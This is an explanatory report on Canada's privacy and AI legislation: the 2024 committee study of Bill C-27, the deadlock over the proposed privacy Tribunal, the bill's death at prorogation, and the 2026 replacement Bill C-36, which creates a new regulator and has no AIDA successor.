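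Many people wanted to separate AIDA from the privacy acts. Bernard Généreux, a Conservative, told the committee that most witnesses had said the government should have introduced two or three bills (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2024). Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc said his party had always wanted to split the bill and pass it in parts. Michael Geist had already called on the government to start again.

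Champagne replied that Canada could not wait. Without AIDA, he wrote, AI systems would "remain unregulated in Canada for many more years", harms would become harder to undo, and uncertainty would drive away investors. "Unregulated" was too strong, because according to his own guide, privacy and human rights law already covered the activities in the seven classes "to some degree". His stronger point was that those laws did not require a company to check for bias before it sold a product. The applicants rejected by the hiring tool would have needed such a check.

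One member argued that the fourth class would let the government control what Canadians saw online, according to a House of Commons transcript of 8 April 2024. The member cited a submission by Barry Sookman and a speech in which the deputy minister, Simon Kennedy, had reportedly linked the amendment to online misinformation. A week later the committee ordered the department to hand over Kennedy's speaking notes, according to its *Minutes of Proceedings*. The draft put duties on companies that used AI to moderate content and gave no minister the power to remove a post. But it left so much to regulations that critics had some reason to ask what those duties would become.

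### Clause by clause, from 8 April 2024

The committee began clause-by-clause study on 8 April. It postponed the bill's title and preamble, as the House's rules require, and started with clause 2, which contained the entire CPPA. The chair, Joël Lightbound, counted 156 amendments to that clause, according to openparliament.ca. Généreux said there were 250 for the whole bill.

The first was Turnbull's proposal to call the CPPA's schedule "Schedule 1", leaving room for AIDA's list of classes in Schedule 2. It passed 6 to 5, with the Conservatives and the NDP's Brian Masse against, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024).

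CPC-1, a Conservative amendment from Brad Vis, came next. It put a preamble in the CPPA itself, where the bill's own preamble would not appear. The amendment called privacy a fundamental right and stated that the handling of personal information should respect minors' privacy "and their best interests".

Turnbull proposed replacing the reference to minors' best interests with a line on their "varying levels of capacity". Schaan explained that judges understood "best interests" in family law but had not settled its meaning in commercial law, so companies might not know how to comply. Vis, who had met Commissioner Dufresne the day before, reported that Dufresne thought the change would make it harder to protect children. Vis also read out a long list of laws and international documents that used the phrase. His best example was a California design code for online services, under which companies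 were to put children's best interests ahead of commercial ones.

Several witnesses had already supported the phrase, including Elizabeth Denham, a former UK information commissioner, and Michael Beauvais, a doctoral candidate in law at the University of Toronto. Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor at the University of Colorado, had explained that it could require a company relying on the "legitimate interest" exception to take children's interests into account.

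On 10 April Turnbull gave way and restored the words. The committee also agreed to remove the references to AI from CPC-1 and then adopted it, having dealt with two amendments in two meetings.

It then moved faster. The committee's *Minutes of Proceedings* for 17 April, and those for 29 April and 22 May, record these changes to the CPPA's definitions:

| Term | What the committee adopted | Date | Recorded vote |
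|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize | No "reasonably foreseeable risk" that someone could identify a person | 17 April | None |
| Lawful authority | Government authority in urgent circumstances, under a reasonable law, or at common law where nobody would expect privacy | 17 April | 11–0 |
| Minor | A person under 18 | 29 April | 10–1 |
| Personal information | Includes inferred information | 29 April | 11–0 |
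| Profiling | Automated use of personal information to evaluate or predict things about a person | 29 April | None |
| Sensitive | Information in which people generally have a high expectation of privacy, with examples | 22 May | 11–0 |
| Significant impact | An impact that meets criteria set by regulation | 22 May | 11–0 |

Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay of the Bloc cast the only vote against the definition of a minor. He had pointed out that Quebec used a lower age, 13, and asked whether teenagers would need their parents' help to have information removed.

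The examples of sensitive information included ethnic origin, political opinions, health, biometric and financial data, passwords and location. Vis's original list also included the contents of people's electronic devices, but the committee dropped that item.

Masse had wanted to remove a reference to "generally accepted best practices" from the test for anonymizing, because the Privacy Commissioner feared that companies would pick weak techniques and call them accepted. Turnbull's replacement test removed the reference but also relaxed the rule that nobody could be identifiable at all. Since the CPPA did not apply to anonymized information, a looser definition would have exempted more data.

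Perkins proposed the definition of "significant impact", the trigger for a person's right to an explanation of an automated decision. The definition left the criteria to regulations, an approach his party had criticized in AIDA.

### Amendment CPC-9 and the Tribunal

On 22 May the Conservative Ryan Williams moved CPC-9, an amendment that would have removed the Tribunal from the CPPA and let the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties directly. A company would have had a chance to make its case before any penalty and could have sought judicial review afterwards. Courts could not have ordered the Commissioner to pay anyone's legal costs. Passing CPC-9 would also have prevented members from moving four conflicting amendments.

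It also deleted the right of individuals to sue. Perkins said this was a drafting error, and on 27 May he moved a subamendment to restore the right without the old conditions. The customer of the clothing shop could then have gone to court without waiting for the Commissioner. Schaan warned of a "class-action factory", and Chhabra added that courts and the Commissioner might interpret the act differently. Perkins accepted that his wording would open a second route, and thought people should have that choice.

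| | Bill as tabled | CPC-9 with the subamendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes a penalty | The Tribunal, usually on the Commissioner's recommendation | The Commissioner |
| How a company challenges the Commissioner | Appeal to the Tribunal, then judicial review | Judicial review |
| When an individual can sue | After a final finding against the company or a conviction | At any time |

Williams called the Tribunal "completely unnecessary and counterproductive" in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #124 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He argued mainly that it would cause delay, because companies that could appeal the Commissioner's penalties to another body would have a reason to fight on instead of settling. Therrien had made the same point about C-11. Williams also objected to putting a tribunal chosen by the government between the courts and an independent officer of Parliament.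 He feared it would complicate joint investigations with the provinces, such as the one into Clearview AI, which had scraped photographs from social media to build a facial recognition database. Alberta's privacy commissioner had also raised this concern with the committee.

Chhabra defended the Tribunal on grounds of fairness. The CPPA would let the Commissioner issue binding orders, and Chhabra thought the same person should not also investigate, judge and fine companies. By his count, about 50 of the Commissioner's cases had gone to court since 2003, and the courts had disagreed with the Commissioner in 70% of them. Williams had told the committee that the courts had done so only once in 40 years. Williams also said that no peer nation had a privacy tribunal, but Chhabra named Australia, New Zealand and Ireland as having something similar.

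Chhabra also expected the Tribunal to save time because it would defer to the Commissioner, while a court would hear the case afresh. This was a weak argument against CPC-9, which provided for judicial review rather than a fresh hearing. He was right that under the bill as tabled, the Commissioner could issue orders quickly, without asking the Tribunal first. But he told Perkins that the Tribunal would only set the amount of a penalty. It would also hear appeals, as he acknowledged to Garon in another exchange recorded on openparliament.ca.

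Both sides cited witnesses in support of their position on the Tribunal. Williams listed opponents including the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, the consumer group Option consommateurs, the lawyer David Fraser, Therrien and Dufresne. Runa Angus, another official, named Geist, the lawyers Adam Kardash and Scott Lamb, Antoine Guilmain, Michelle Gordon and Denham as supporters. Denham was on both lists, and Williams then read out her testimony that the Tribunal "limits the independence" of the Commissioner, which seems to be a criticism.

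In October 2023, Dufresne had told the committee that the Tribunal would be a "fourth layer of review" and would make complaints slower and more expensive. According to openparliament.ca, he offered two solutions: send the Tribunal's decisions directly to the Federal Court of Appeal, or let his office issue fines, subject to review by the Federal Court. He also accepted that larger penalties might call for more procedural fairness. Chhabra told members that they could not adopt the first solution because C-27 did not amend the Federal Courts Act. If Chhabra was right, the committee could adopt only the second, which was the one in CPC-9.

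The case for a separate check on large fines was reasonable, but a court could have provided one. The government never fully explained why it also needed a new tribunal.

### The impasse of 26 September 2024

The committee had not voted on CPC-9 when it broke for the summer. Lightbound hoped members would use the time to consider how to proceed with the bill. In September they returned to the same subamendment.

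On 23 September the committee agreed to a motion from Turnbull to pause its work on C-27 until 21 October. It would spend two weeks on a study of credit cards that Masse had proposed, while the government looked for a way to resolve the dispute over the Tribunal.

The committee last met on the bill before the pause on 26 September and spent about five minutes on it. Perkins restated the case for CPC-9, and Masse suggested waiting for the government's new position. Perkins then moved a study of subsidies for electric vehicles, which the committee rejected by 7 votes to 4 after a long debate.

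Perkins then responded to Champagne, whom *La Presse* had quoted the day before as accusing the opposition parties of slowing the bill for over a year. He moved that the committee express its disagreement and write to ask the Minister to make the Liberal members stop their filibuster. In the motion, he accused them of blocking five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings. He also accused Champagne of delaying second reading for a year, though the House had started that debate within five months of the bill's introduction and voted just over ten months after it.

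In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Turnbull agreed that "we've reached an impasse" but denied that there had been a filibuster, saying that members of every party had been asking officials for clarity. Masse thought the government side had been delaying, and called the Tribunal "really the major blocking point". He still hoped to save the privacy reform, but doubted that Parliament had time to deal with AI. The Conservatives had also used up meeting time with motions on other subjects.

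Turnbull tried to adjourn the debate and lost the vote 6 to 5. Garon then suggested a milder letter, and Perkins withdrew his motion by unanimous consent. The *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology record that Lightbound would instead write to Champagne, urging him "to be more cautious in his public communications" about the committee's work. Members did not vote on CPC-9 or its subamendment.

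The committee did not return to the bill on 21 October as planned. On 24 October, it was hearing witnesses on credit cards. Savard-Tremblay later reminded Champagne that the committee had set C-27 aside for three months to give him time to propose a solution on the Tribunal. Members were still on clause 2 and never reached AIDA, in clause 39.

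## Prorogation and the replacement bill, January 2025 to December 2026

On 26 September 2024, the day INDU last met on C-27, the Speaker ruled that the government had not fully complied with a House order from June to hand over documents about Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a federal fund for green technology with a record of conflicts of interest. The government had withheld some documents and blacked out parts of others. The ruling began a dispute over the House's own powers, known as a question of privilege, which takes priority over nearly all other business. The Conservatives kept the dispute going until the House rose in December, and it would probably have held up the bill even if the committee had finished with it.

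The privilege dispute stalled business in the House but not in its committees. INDU kept meeting that autumn and could have worked on C-27 if its members had agreed on the Tribunal. At most, the dispute removed any reason to hurry, because the House was barely advancing bills and C-27 would have been delayed there even after leaving committee.

### Prorogation, then an election

On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister once the Liberals had chosen a new leader. At his request, the Governor General prorogued Parliament until 24 March. Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 Timeline of Developments* (2026) records that C-27 died as a result and that INDU's study of it ended. Prorogation ends all government bills that have not become law and all work the House has assigned to committees.

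When a new session of the same Parliament opens after a prorogation, the House can vote to bring back a government bill at the stage it had reached, which for C-27 was committee. The Liberals had no majority, so they would have needed another party's votes to revive the bill, and the committee would then have resumed the argument over CPC-9.

Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau in March. On 23 March, the day before the new session was due to begin, he asked the Governor General to dissolve Parliament for an election. This ended the option of reviving C-27, because a new Parliament cannot revive government bills from the previous one. The Liberals won the election in April and the new Parliament opened on 26 May, but anything the government wanted to keep from C-27 had to start again at first reading.

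PIPEDA stayed in force, and the Department of Justice, in a statement on the replacement bill tabled in August 2026, still described it as the law that sets the rules for businesses. The Privacy Commissioner's powers are as limited as they were in 2022. One worry behind the reform was that PIPEDA would fail the European Commission's adequacy review. That worry had eased in January 2024, when the Commission finished the review and kept Canada's adequacy finding.

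Canada still has no general federal statute on AI. Federal departments follow an internal directive on automated decisions, and some companies have signed a voluntary code on generative AI that Champagne launched in September 2023. AI companies must otherwise follow federal and provincial laws written for other purposes, such as human rights and privacy laws.

### What the new minister did with AIDA

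Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. In a speech in Ottawa in June 2025, Solomon said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and would now focus on the economic benefits of AI. He thought the government had to re-examine AIDA in a changed world, since neither the United States nor China wanted binding limits, but he did not say it had been abandoned. His legislative priority was privacy and data protection.

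Carney launched a national strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, the strategy signalled that the government would address AI risks through targeted laws, including a new privacy act, rather than a standalone AI statute. In 2023, by contrast, Champagne had warned that without AIDA, AI would go unregulated for many more years.

Two bills followed within eleven days. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, was introduced on 10 June and would put safety duties on social media platforms, chatbot services and other online services. Solomon tabled Bill C-36 on 15 June. It would repeal the privacy part of PIPEDA and enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (PPCDA). The law firm Fasken counts it as the third attempt at this reform in six years. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes that C-36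 contains neither C-27's Tribunal nor anything like AIDA.

### A fundamental right, and children's data

C-36 recognizes privacy as a fundamental right. The government had resisted putting this into the law in 2022, but it proposed the change as an amendment in 2023 and INDU wrote it into the CPPA in 2024, so the issue was largely settled by 2026.

It is less certain how much weight the right will carry against a company's interests. The Department of Justice describes the PPCDA as balancing people's interest in protecting their information with "organizations' needs", the same balance Commissioner Therrien complained about in C-11. Section 86 goes further by requiring the regulator, whenever it uses its powers, to consider factors including the size and revenue of organizations, Canada's trade obligations, and the importance of supporting economic growth, competition and innovation. Gowling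 WLG reads this as a sign that enforcement will be proportionate. A company's lawyers could also use these factors to argue for a smaller penalty.

C-36 gives children more protection than C-27 did. The tabled C-27 treated minors' information as sensitive but did not define a minor. C-36 defines a child as anyone under 18 and lists a child's personal information as sensitive, which affects how long a company may keep it, how well the company must secure it and whether the company needs express consent. The section 86 factors also include the "best interests of children", so a regulator would have to apply a phrase that INDU spent two meetings arguing over in April 2024.

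Other changes from the committee's months of work on clause 2 appear in C-36. The bill lets a company treat data as anonymized if there is no "reasonably foreseeable risk" that someone could identify a person from it, which is the test INDU adopted. As INDU had wanted, it defines "sensitive" with a list that includes health, political opinions and biometric information. Gowling WLG's description of the list does not mention financial data, passwords or location, all of which INDU had included.

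C-36 lets companies do somewhat more without consent than C-27 would have. The "legitimate interest" exception now extends to disclosure, if a reasonable person would expect it and the organization has first completed a privacy impact assessment. The exception still excludes attempts to influence people, so the clothing shop could not use it to pass a customer's purchase history to an advertiser that wanted to target her. C-36 also requires a privacy impact assessment before a company sends personal information out of Canada.

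### Who investigates and who imposes the penalty

The largest change from C-27 is in enforcement. C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission, and C-36 would rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission and make it the privacy regulator for businesses. Cabinet would appoint its five full-time members and designate one of them as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. The existing Privacy Commissioner would continue to oversee government institutions but no longer the private sector.

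| | PIPEDA | C-27 as tabled | C-36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Privacy Commissioner | Privacy Commissioner | Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner |
| Who can order a company to comply | Federal Court | Privacy Commissioner | The Commission, or its Commissioner by a notice open to review |
| Who decides on a penalty | Nobody | The Tribunal, usually on the Privacy Commissioner's recommendation | The Commissioner proposes, the Commission reviews and imposes |
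| Where a company goes next | Federal Court | The Tribunal, then judicial review | The Commission, then the Federal Court |

If the customer of the clothing shop made her complaint under C-36, the new Commissioner would investigate. If mediation or a compliance agreement did not end the case early, the Commissioner could send the shop a notice of contravention with a proposed order and penalty. Either the shop or the customer could ask the Commission to review the Commissioner's decision, and the shop could then appeal to the Federal Court. As under C-27, the customer could sue for damages only after this process had established a contravention. She would then have two years to do so. The bill does not include the freer right to sue that Perkins proposed in May 2024.

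The maximum penalties are the same as in C-27, but press coverage has blurred the two tiers. *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026) leads with $25 million or 5% of global revenue, but a company would face that penalty only if a court convicted it of an offence such as knowingly hiding a data breach or defying the Commission. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) gives the limit for an ordinary contravention, which is $10 million or 3% of global revenue. Four years of inflation have slightly reduced the real value of the fixed sums since Champagne proposed them.

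### Automated decisions without AIDA

Section 63 is the closest C-36 comes to regulating AI in general. It covers automated systems from simple rules to neural networks. If one makes a prediction, recommendation or decision about a person that could have "a legal or similarly significant effect", the person can ask for much the same explanation as under C-27.

C-27's trigger was a "significant impact", which Gowling WLG considers a lower bar than C-36's, so the new bill may cover fewer decisions. The new wording closely follows the GDPR and gives companies more certainty than INDU's version, which left the criteria to regulations. C-36 would also let the rejected loan applicant put her case in writing to an employee with the power to review the decision, which C-27 did not explicitly allow.

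None of this replaces AIDA. Section 63 helps people who already know or suspect that an automated system assessed them, and who ask about it. AIDA, with the 2023 amendments, would have required the Montreal company to check its hiring tool for bias before using it on any applicant, and would have put duties on developers of general-purpose systems. C-34 would cover some of those developers through its rules on chatbot services, but it deals with online safety, and ranking job applicants is not obviously an online safety problem.

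### The argument over the new Commission

There is a reasonable case for the Commission. C-36 keeps some of the separation of roles the government wanted from the Tribunal, without creating a body only for privacy cases. Privacy and online safety problems often arise together at the same companies. C-36 also provides for the Commission to coordinate with the competition and broadcasting regulators and with the provinces. The Logic (2026) described Solomon's plan as expanding the safety regulator to police data privacy and security in the age of AI.

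However, the reviewing body is less separate from the Commissioner than it was in C-27. The Commissioner is a member of the body that reviews the Commissioner's decisions, and the other members are the Commissioner's colleagues. A company can still challenge a commissioner's decision before a second body and then in court, and Dufresne and Williams had objected to the delay these steps would cause.

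The campaign group OpenMedia's main concern is the regulator's independence. In *Fix Bill C-36*, it welcomes the fundamental right and the stronger rules on consent and deletion, but calls the bill "a wolf in sheep’s clothing" because it takes enforcement away from the Privacy Commissioner. The group objects that the cabinet would appoint the new regulator, which would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. It adds that no comparable democracy merges its privacy and safety regulators in this way.

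The cabinet also appoints the Privacy Commissioner, which weakens the point about appointments, although that appointment needs the approval of both Houses and the Commissioner reports to Parliament rather than to a minister. The conflict of interest, which Scassa had already raised about AIDA, is harder to dismiss. C-36 at least puts a commission between the minister and the companies, but it extends the conflict to privacy, where Canada already had an independent watchdog.

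The supporters of CPC-9 have therefore got only half of what they wanted. The Tribunal is gone, but C-36 would also remove the Privacy Commissioner's power over business.

### Where the bills stand

C-36 has not become law. In late August 2026, Parliament's record listed it at second reading, with no debate yet held. Rijo wrote on 19 September, two days before the House was due back, that the fall session would decide the bill's fate. Its progress between then and early December is unconfirmed.

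C-36 also depends on C-34, which would create its regulator. In late July, Parliament of Canada's *C-34* showed that bill, like C-36, as introduced but not debated. The government has separated privacy reform from AIDA but tied it to a bill on social media and chatbots, which may prove just as contentious. If C-34 fails, Parliament will have to rewrite C-36 or find it another regulator.

Neither bill is a general AI law, and by the summer of 2026 the government had introduced no successor to AIDA. According to Parliament Audit, Michael Geist estimates that the PPCDA's privacy rules would not take effect until around 2030, thirty years after Parliament passed PIPEDA.
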